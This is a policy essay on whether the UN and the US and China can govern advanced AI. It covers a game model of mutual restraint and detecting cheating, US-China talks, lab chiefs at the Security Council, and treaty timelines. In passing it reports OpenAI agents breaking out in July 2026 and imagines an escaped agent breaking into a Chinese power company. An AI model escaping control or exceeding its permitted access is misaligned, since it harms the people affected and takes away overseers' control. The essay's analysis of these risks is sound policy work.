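Both states do better by holding back together than by racing together, even if there is no danger. But each is tempted to cheat. If nobody can detect cheating, a state that races alone gets an average of 100(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 100 − 200*p*. That is less than 60 only if *p* is above 20 percent.

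Now suppose that the other state detects cheating with probability *d* and immediately starts racing too. A cheat that gets caught then ends up in a mutual race, worth 50 − 150*p*. Holding back is the better choice when:

*d*(50 − 150*p*) + (1 − *d*)(100 − 200*p*) < 60

If a government puts the danger at *p* = 10 percent, the chance of catching it cheating, *d*, must be above about 44 percent to keep it honest. At *p* = 0, *d* must be above 80 percent. Inspectors therefore don't have to be perfect, but they must be much more likely to catch a government that isn't worried about AI. If Washington thinks there is no danger and Beijing puts it at 10 percent, China must be able to catch American cheating more than 80 percent of the time, while the United States must be able to catch Chinese cheating only a little more than about 44 percent of the time.

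Late detection is much less useful. Suppose the rival notices so late that the cheat, with its head start, gets 70 from the mutual race instead of 50. At *p* = 10 percent, *d* now has to exceed 74 percent. At *p* = 0, even certain detection isn't enough, because 70 is still more than 60.

Governments can also keep racing when both are frightened. If its rival is already racing, a state gets −100*p* on average by holding back and 50 − 150*p* by racing, which is higher unless catastrophe is certain. Each government may therefore prefer a treaty but still be unwilling to stop first. Even at *p* = 30 percent, if neither can detect cheating, holding back is worthwhile only for a government that is at least about 64 percent sure its rival will do the same. This is a good reason for both to slow down together in small steps, so that neither risks much by trusting the other at first.

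Real governments don't know *p*, and they disagree about it. There are more than two developers, and most are companies. But the game shows why it isn't enough to ask whether a government wants AI.

### What China supports

In public, China is far more favourable to the UN than the United States is. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, said at a briefing in July 2026 that China sees the UN as "the main channel and the main platform" for governing AI. He urged other countries to support this role in a speech to the Security Council on 24 November, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

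China has given up little so far by taking this position. It has a veto in the Security Council and many supporters in the General Assembly, so it has less to fear from the UN than from a group that Western countries run. Xinhua reported that when Fu addressed the Council in September, he asked for better regulation and emergency response, action against terrorists who misuse AI, and caution about military uses, with humans always making the final decision. These measures would not limit the size of Chinese training runs.

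Fu also told the July briefing that "too much regulation" stifles innovation, but he warned that giving companies free rein could expose societies to the dangers of AI. Trump would agree that too much regulation stifles innovation. The two governments disagree much more openly about who should make the rules than about how strict they should be.

Two of China's other positions would make strict rules harder to enforce. China objects to "erecting technological barriers" and to stretching the idea of national security too far, presumably a complaint about American chip restrictions, among other things. MIRI's draft treaty depends on controlling who gets advanced chips. China might accept such controls if it helped run them, but it would probably want the American restrictions lifted in return, and Washington would worry that this would help China catch up.

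China also encourages developers to publish their models as part of courting other countries, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). A strict treaty would have to stop developers from publishing the most dangerous models. That would be a real concession by China, probably larger than the one by the United States, whose leading companies mostly do not publish their best models.

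Other governments could test China's support for UN governance with a specific proposal, such as a trial inspection of one Chinese and one American data centre. If China refused, its support would look mostly rhetorical, but if it agreed, the United States would have to justify not taking part.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American government has been more willing to negotiate with China than its speeches at the UN suggest. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two countries agreed to start new talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Before the September round, the Americans wanted to discuss working together to monitor cyberattacks directed by AI, according to Reuters (2026, *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks*). By 21 September the two sides had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI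 incidents that threaten national security, but *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes mistrust as a continuing obstacle.

Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

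*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese announcements, which are almost identical, except that the American one is about "Super Intelligence". Trump dislikes the term "AI" and uses "superintelligence" for all AI. This is harmless in an announcement but could cause confusion in a treaty, because researchers use the same word for systems far beyond human ability.

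Trump said during the visit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On 10 November his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described plans for the next meeting, in Shenzhen the following week. He expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow development. A day before the leaders were due to gather, public statements still didn't explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

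The channel could still prevent a disaster. If an American company's agents escaped and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might think it was under attack, and a quick call could explain what had happened. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before such a crisis. A channel like this may increase trust, but it does little to detect cheating (*d* in the game), because each government decides what to report.

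Former American officials told Chow that talks with China give Washington insight into the country's advances and vulnerabilities. China can presumably learn similar things about the United States. Both therefore have a reason to keep talking even if they never agree on limits, but also a reason to be guarded about what they say.

American voters may push their government further. In September, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) described a public that disliked data centres and was frightened by predictions of doom. But people who are afraid of AI may still dislike having Chinese inspectors in the United States, so public pressure is more likely to produce American laws first. Those laws could help a treaty later, because a country that restrains its own companies has good reason to want its rivals to do the same.

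Politicians had noticed this mood. Less than two months before the midterm elections, members of Congress were pressing the Speaker to keep the House in session and act on AI. Berkowitz saw no similar change of mood in China.

### The Security Council hears from the companies

On 23 September, while Xi was on his way to Washington, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France organised the meeting. According to the Center on International Cooperation, AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in that year's General Assembly debate, whereas only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier.

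Three company chiefs and Yoshua Bengio addressed the Council. Xinhua listed most of their requests, and Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reported Bengio's call for licensing:

| Speaker | Requests |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring abilities and risks; fast and accurate incident reports; secure channels for sharing threats and software flaws |
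| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Narrow agreements that all states can support; ways for states to assess models and verify promises; common tests for misuse and loss of control; notification of serious incidents |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents, possibly with mandatory sharing of full records of what AI agents did; more open-source AI |
| Yoshua Bengio, UN scientific panel | Licences for frontier AI; a common definition of an incident and a shared way to report one; agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |

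All four wanted better reporting of incidents. A UN body could collect such reports without inspectors, as long as companies and governments were honest. Amodei's request for verification and Bengio's for licensing go much further, because somebody would need access to the laboratories and the power to refuse permission. Altman said that companies shouldn't build a system unless they have strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. This rule would be much stricter if an outside body judged the evidence than if each company judged its own.

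Delangue, whose company was attacked in July, disagreed with the others about what to fear. He thought the biggest risk was "asymmetry", in which attackers, a few companies or a few countries have powerful AI and everyone else does not. He also warned against frightening people with science-fiction imagery. Open-source AI would reduce the asymmetry, but it would also put dangerous models beyond the reach of inspectors. Governments could reasonably accept his proposal for sharing records without accepting his view of open models.

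The permanent members of the Security Council took very different positions. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, agreed with the companies that "it cannot be left to them to prevent disaster" and wanted Britain's G20 presidency to seek a single set of global standards. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, said the world must regulate AI as it had regulated the atom. France also argued that AI gives more people access to dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, which would make AI a matter for the Council. China wanted the UN in charge and criticised exclusive groups that force countries to choose sides. The United States rejected any new global structure.

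At the meeting, the heads of two leading American companies asked for more international control than their own government would accept. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group said the UN wasn't in the driver's seat but "hasn't been kicked out of the car yet". His assessment seems about right, although the companies' support matters less if it isn't sincere.

### What the companies want

Eleven days before the meeting, Amodei had published an essay saying that companies needed to "pace the frontier", meaning to develop the most advanced models more slowly. Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea within nine hours. Companies would likely do this if each wanted to slow down provided the others did, like the two states in the game, but they would also likely do it if they wanted to look responsible before Congress regulated them.

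Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna within hours. Forlini and Nolan (2026) explain in *What AI slowdown?* that these were cheaper models for everyday work and not a major step up in ability. So neither company clearly broke the pledge, but it was too vague for anyone to say what would have broken it. The releases show that the two companies are still competing hard for customers, in what Forlini and Nolan describe as a price war.

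OpenAI's example is more convincing. Altman told the Council that his company had slowed down on its own before and would do so again (ABC News). After discovering the July breakout, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on its newest models for about two weeks. *AI越强，OpenAI和Anthropic为什么反而想踩刹车？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, gives details from OpenAI's own account. In August the company found early signs that its Astra model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability, and moved the model to a more secure environment. Over the next week, the computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent.

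OpenAI gave something up by doing this, and no law seems to have required it. But it gave its other models 17.2 percent more computing power, which offset about 85 percent of the reduction. It slowed the work that looked most dangerous while keeping nearly all of its chips in use. A treaty might well get companies to do the same, but getting them to leave their chips idle would be much harder.

The chemical industry faced a simpler decision about the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) than OpenAI and Anthropic would face about limits on AI. Chemical companies earned little from the weapons the treaty banned and stood to lose exports if the United States didn't join. OpenAI and Anthropic's main products are their most capable models, so a limit on those models could threaten the value of the whole company.

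The leading AI companies' interests overlap with the chemical industry's in one respect, since large companies usually prefer one set of rules to many. OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* supports federal rules that would override state laws on the same frontier risks, and American leadership in setting international standards. Semafor's *AI CEOs talk global standards at G7* reports that, after a G7 lunch Altman attended, his colleague Chris Lehane said he hoped that standards shared by democratic countries would help ensure "continued access to the frontier models". Such access would also let OpenAI keep selling in those countries.

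Critics suspect worse motives. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that refusing would show they only wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect them from competitors. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had predicted similar accusations in June, when Amodei called for mandatory testing. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that slowing down may simply be good business, because spending billions on ever larger models is a poor sales pitch.

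These suspicions are reasonable, but a company can support a good rule for selfish reasons, so it is more useful to ask how the rule would burden the company proposing it. Licences with high fixed costs would hurt small competitors most, so governments should be wary of such licences unless they apply only to the largest developers, as California's law mostly does. Outside verification would be hardest on OpenAI and Anthropic, because they have the most secrets to protect. If they still supported it when a government proposed inspections, that would be much better evidence of sincerity than a speech.

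In his challenge, Sacks also ignores why a company might not want to slow down alone. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. On this view, companies can't slow down for long without a treaty, but they can also use the argument as an excuse to continue while there isn't one.

### What would change the leading states' interests

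A serious incident could raise both governments' estimates of *p*. The closest precedent is probably the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in April 1986, which the Soviet Union did not admit for two days. Five months later, governments adopted a convention requiring states to warn others of nuclear accidents that might affect them. They did not adopt a general treaty on the safety of nuclear power stations until 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports rather than on inspectors. The American and Chinese response to the events of summer 2026 looks similar so far, because the two governments agreed to warn each other but did not limit their training runs.

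The two governments may also draw different lessons from an incident. If a Chinese model escaped, Americans might conclude that China was careless and that the United States had to stay ahead. If the model were American, China might not believe the escape was an accident. A joint investigation would help, and the two governments could use the new dialogue to agree in advance on how to run one. A small incident may not be enough to persuade them to accept limits, since the world's largest AI power still called the existential danger a hoax after the July breakout.

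Better verification would work even if nobody became more worried. It is also the only one of these changes that governments can bring about deliberately and safely. But a government that sees little danger needs the strongest verification, and judging by the game, inspectors would have to catch cheating early as well as reliably. A later American president who puts *p* higher might accept a system that Trump would reject, which is a good reason to develop verification methods now.

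Whether one state is ahead also matters. In the game, both states got 50 from a mutual race. Suppose instead that the leader expects 75 and the other state expects 25. The leader's average result from racing is then 75 − 175*p*, so it prefers racing to a treaty worth 60 unless *p* is above about 9 percent. The state that is behind always prefers the treaty. This roughly fits how the United States and China talk about global governance, although China has not offered to stop racing either.

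If both sides recognised which state was ahead and neither expected that to change soon, they could bargain over how to divide the value of restraint. In the game, mutual restraint is worth 120 in total. If the treaty gave the leader 80 and the other state 40, both would do better than in a race, even with no danger. In practice, the United States might keep a larger allowance of computing power. China would find this hard to accept if it seemed permanent, so the allowances would probably have to change over time.

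The lead harms a treaty most when the two governments disagree about it. If each expects to win and get 75, and neither sees any danger, they want at least 150 between them, but there is only 120 to share. If both put the danger at *p* = 10 percent, each would expect 57.5 from racing, and a deal would be possible again. The two countries could reduce their disagreement about the lead by exchanging test results as well as testing methods, though a government that found it was far behind might prefer to keep its results secret.

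## Can the United Nations act quickly enough?

If Washington and Beijing decided tomorrow that they wanted limits on AI, the limits would have no legal force until diplomats had written a treaty and enough governments had ratified it. Past treaties took very different amounts of time to get that far:

| Treaty | Talks began | Ready to sign | In force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 2 years 1 month |
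| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 4 years 7 months |
| BWC | July 1969 | April 1972 | March 1975 | 5 years 8 months |
| CWC | March 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 17 years 1 month |

The starting dates are partly a matter of choice. The table counts from the first American draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the first British draft of the BWC, the creation of a chemical weapons working group in Geneva, and the first negotiating session on the Montreal Protocol. But governments began discussing an ozone treaty in January 1982, so it would be equally reasonable to say that the Montreal Protocol took seven years.

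### What made the fast treaties fast

The Montreal negotiators had a lot of finished work to build on. The Vienna Convention had given them an agreed aim and a procedure for adding protocols. In May 1985 British scientists had reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and the following year DuPont, the largest producer of the chemicals responsible, stopped opposing international limits.

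The first limits were also mild. Rich countries had to halve their use of the main chemicals by 1998, and members could tighten the limits later without another round of ratification. They did so in 1990, agreeing to phase the chemicals out completely. An AI treaty could also start with a loose limit and a quick procedure for lowering it, but AGI could arrive while the limit is still loose.

The protocol needed only eleven ratifications to take effect, provided that those countries accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption. The treaty banning all nuclear test explosions has a much worse rule, which is that 44 named states must ratify it before it takes effect. It opened for signature in September 1996, and thirty years later the United States and China still haven't ratified it. Its monitoring stations work anyway, and detected all six of North Korea's tests. So governments can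 start some of the practical work before a treaty is in force, if they are willing to pay for it.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty was ready to sign less than eleven months after the superpowers submitted identical drafts. It also didn't have to create an inspectorate, because the IAEA had existed since 1957 and could take on the job. AI has no such agency, which is another reason to run trial inspections, as researchers have proposed, before anyone drafts a treaty.

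Negotiators finished the BWC sooner by leaving out inspections. The CWC took more than four times as long to reach signature, and the Soviet refusal to accept compulsory inspections explains only part of the difference. After the Soviet Union accepted them in 1987, diplomats still needed five years to finish the text.

In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union finished a partial ban on nuclear tests in twelve days, after nearly five years of failed talks on a complete one. They did it by leaving out underground tests, which the Americans thought they couldn't verify without inspections on Soviet soil. Both superpowers then went on testing underground for decades. An AI treaty could similarly limit only what satellites can see, such as the construction of very large data centres. Diplomats might well finish such a treaty in months, but it would do nothing about better training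 methods or the chips already in use.

### How long AGI might take

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by about two decades. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). The update's forecasters all now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a large, deliberate slowdown in development. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent.

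*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported much later dates. The institute asked experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong records of prediction, when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

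The group with the earlier date uses the harder milestone, so different definitions can't explain the gap. Timing may explain part of it, since the institute ran its survey in April and May, before a summer of rapid progress. But the AI Futures Project has also revised its dates a lot in a short time, and they could easily change again.

Suppose that treaty talks began in January 2027 and went exactly as fast as one of the four earlier treaties:

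| At the speed of the | Ready to sign | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | October 2027 | February 2029 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | December 2029 | August 2031 |
| BWC | October 2029 | September 2032 |
| CWC | November 2039 | February 2044 |

Even the slowest treaty would be in force before 2047, but none would be in force before 2028. The UN therefore has time for a treaty as elaborate as the CWC if the surveyed experts are right, but governments may not have time for any treaty if the AI Futures Project is right.

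A government can combine the two groups' forecasts. If it trusted both groups equally, and took the later forecasts to mean almost no chance of such AI before 2028, it would put the chance by then at about one in four. That is too high for it to rely on a treaty for protection during the next two years, but low enough that starting talks now would probably be worthwhile.

A late treaty could still be useful against some dangers. Five countries already had nuclear weapons when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, but the treaty has probably helped keep the number to nine. A treaty that arrived after AGI might similarly limit how many governments had it. But it would not help if the first system had already escaped human control.

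### What the UN has set up so far

The subject no longer lacks attention. During the Assembly's general debate in September 2026, more delegations talked about AI than about climate change or human rights, as Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reports. The UN has also created new bodies to deal with it, none of which can give orders:

| Step | Date | What it can do | What it can't decide |
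|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Body's final report | September 2024 | Recommend new institutions | Whether governments create them |
| Global Digital Compact | September 2024 | Commit governments politically to a panel and a dialogue | Legal duties for states or companies |
| General Assembly resolution | August 2025 | Create the panel and the dialogue and set their terms | Rules for AI developers |
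| Scientific panel | Appointed February 2026 | Assess existing research in annual reports and shorter briefs | Policy, or what data a company must hand over |
| Geneva dialogue | July 2026 | Let governments, companies and others compare views | Anything binding |

The panel came directly from the Advisory Body's recommendation, according to the United Nations Information Center in Washington. Governments endorsed the idea in the Compact within days, but took another eleven months to agree on the terms. They adopted the resolution by consensus. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the European Union was pleased with the consensus, and that Iraq, speaking for China and the Group of 77, a large group of developing countries, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility". Iraq added that other countries shouldn't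 mistake this flexibility for giving up on help for poorer states.

The Secretary-General then recommended 40 experts. They were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and serve in a personal capacity until February 2029, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026, but no longer by consensus. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the United States asked for a recorded vote. Only Paraguay joined it in voting no, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). No country has a veto in the Assembly, so the panel went ahead despite the objection of the world's leading AI power. An inspectorate could not override American objections in the same way, because it would need American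 permission to enter American data centres.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the panel's appointment. That was quick compared with the UN's climate panel, which took 21 months from its first session to its first report, although the AI report was only preliminary. Its main warning is that current safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing abilities. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to regulate well but may find that it is too late to act once the evidence is clear. The dilemma is worse for treaty negotiators, who must also allow for years of talks.

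The political process took much longer than the scientific work. Twenty-one months passed between the Advisory Body's final report and the panel's first one, even though the panel only summarises research. If training methods were improving sixfold a year, the computation needed for a given level of ability fell by a factor of about 24 in that time.

The Geneva dialogue followed on 6 and 7 July and ended with a summary by the co-chairs instead of a text negotiated by governments. The second dialogue, in New York in May 2027, has a slightly stronger mandate. Its co-chairs are supposed to consult governments and agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, which is itself non-binding.

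By mid-2027 the UN's official process may have produced an agreed list of priorities. Guterres wants a whole framework by about six months later. Governments could use the New York consultations to start on his framework, but the resolution doesn't require them to.

### The Second Committee splits

A vote in the last week of November 2026 made even the agreed list look harder. Russia had put a draft resolution on AI to the Second Committee, the General Assembly committee on economic and development questions, where every member state has a seat. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to a UN press release that EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) summarises. (Russia's delegation counted 42 abstentions.)

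The text was fairly modest. It would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian uses of AI in development, and support the scientific panel and the dialogue. RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), a Russian news agency's report based on the delegation's account, says the text also calls for technology transfer, stronger "digital sovereignty" and a smaller gap between rich and poor countries. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) names Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors and quotes a passage on protecting human rights throughout the life of an AI system.

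The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. This objection was probably partly about open-source AI, because Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said some countries had complained during the talks about too much emphasis on it. The European Union, for which Ireland spoke, complained that the text went back on something members had already agreed, and that it tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussion there had begun. Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural.

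Chumakov instead said that Western countries opposed the draft because it put help for developing countries first and expressed concern about a few companies and states controlling the technology. This may be partly true, but it doesn't explain every vote against the draft. Norway, Canada and Australia voted against the Russian text two months after signing the leaders' call for stronger control of frontier AI. They seem to have been defending the process that the Assembly had agreed on in 2025, and they surely also disliked letting Russia lead.

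Some other votes were less predictable. Mexico voted in favour but asked members to respect the mandates they had already given the panel and the dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the New York dialogue.

The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December, and the result will not be binding. Even so, members could not agree on a text supporting the panel and the dialogue, which they had agreed on by consensus only fifteen months earlier. More countries voted against the draft or abstained than voted for it. If a procedural dispute can divide members over a resolution about development, a treaty restricting the most valuable products of American and Chinese companies would surely be harder to agree on.

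### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

The UN's talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, are the closest test of whether it can write binding rules for AI. In November 2013, parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to discuss these weapons. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, they agreed to start drafting rules, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

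A group of government experts has two years, 2027 and 2028, to prepare what the decision calls an "international instrument". Governments will decide only afterwards whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The text uses "elaborate" because some countries would not accept "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

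The convention's 128 parties work by consensus, so a large majority wasn't enough. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating one. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) says the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover the technology. According to The Science Diplomat, the United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement.

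Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that governments had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions are fair. The experts now have to draft an instrument, whereas their 2023 mandate asked only for elements of one. But the instrument may be voluntary, and armies are using more and more autonomy in the meantime.

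Members of the same convention have acted much faster before. They adopted a protocol against blinding laser weapons in October 1995 under the same consensus rule, after less than two years of formal talks, and it took effect in July 1998. But hardly any army had such lasers or thought it needed them, and the United States had dropped its opposition to a ban a few weeks before the vote. If the autonomous weapons experts finish on time, and a binding protocol then takes as long to come into force as the laser protocol did, it will apply from about autumn 2031, 18 years after governments began work on the issue.

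Supporters of a ban could leave the convention and go to the General Assembly, where a majority can start treaty negotiations. In 2017 a conference convened by the Assembly wrote a complete ban on nuclear weapons in less than four months, and 122 countries voted for it. The ban took effect in January 2021, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined it.

The UN can therefore write a treaty quickly if it doesn't wait for the states whose weapons are at issue. Smaller coalitions outside the UN can also move quickly, but they too leave those states out. Requiring consensus keeps powerful states in the negotiations, but it also lets them set the pace, and they have moved slowly on autonomous weapons. AGI would probably be harder to agree on, since it matters to whole economies as well as to armies.

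### Which jobs the UN can do in time

Scientific assessment is the only one of the five jobs of governance that the UN has shown it can do quickly enough to matter. The panel can publish a brief within months of an event, as it did after OpenAI's agents broke out in July, and no single government can block publication. But the panel still has limited access to what the companies know.

The UN might be able to set standards quickly enough, but it has not yet shown that it can. Governments could probably agree within a year on a common form for reporting incidents, because a voluntary form needs no ratification. Guterres might meet his deadline if he sought only that. So far, governments and companies working outside the UN are doing most of the work on tests for misuse and loss of control, and the UN's best contribution may be to get more countries to adopt those tests.

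Sharing benefits has been slow, mostly for lack of money, as Zambia's complaint suggests. Delay does less harm here than it would in verification. A clinic still benefits from useful software that arrives in 2031, but an inspector who arrives after a dangerous model has been copied has mostly missed the chance to contain it.

The UN has not begun to build an inspectorate for AI, and the governments concerned haven't asked it to. If they did, the OPCW's history suggests that the UN could save time by preparing before a treaty took effect. A preparatory commission started work in The Hague in February 1993, a month after the CWC opened for signature, and spent four years recruiting inspectors, training them and settling procedures. The first inspections could therefore begin in June 1997, little more than a month after the convention took effect. A commission on AI could start even earlier,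 before there was a treaty to sign, and test its methods in the data centres of countries that volunteered.

The Security Council can act on enforcement much faster than any treaty can. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it ordered every state to criminalize financing terrorism and to freeze terrorists' money. After an AI disaster, the Council could probably act just as fast against a criminal group or a small country, though the veto would still protect the United States and China.
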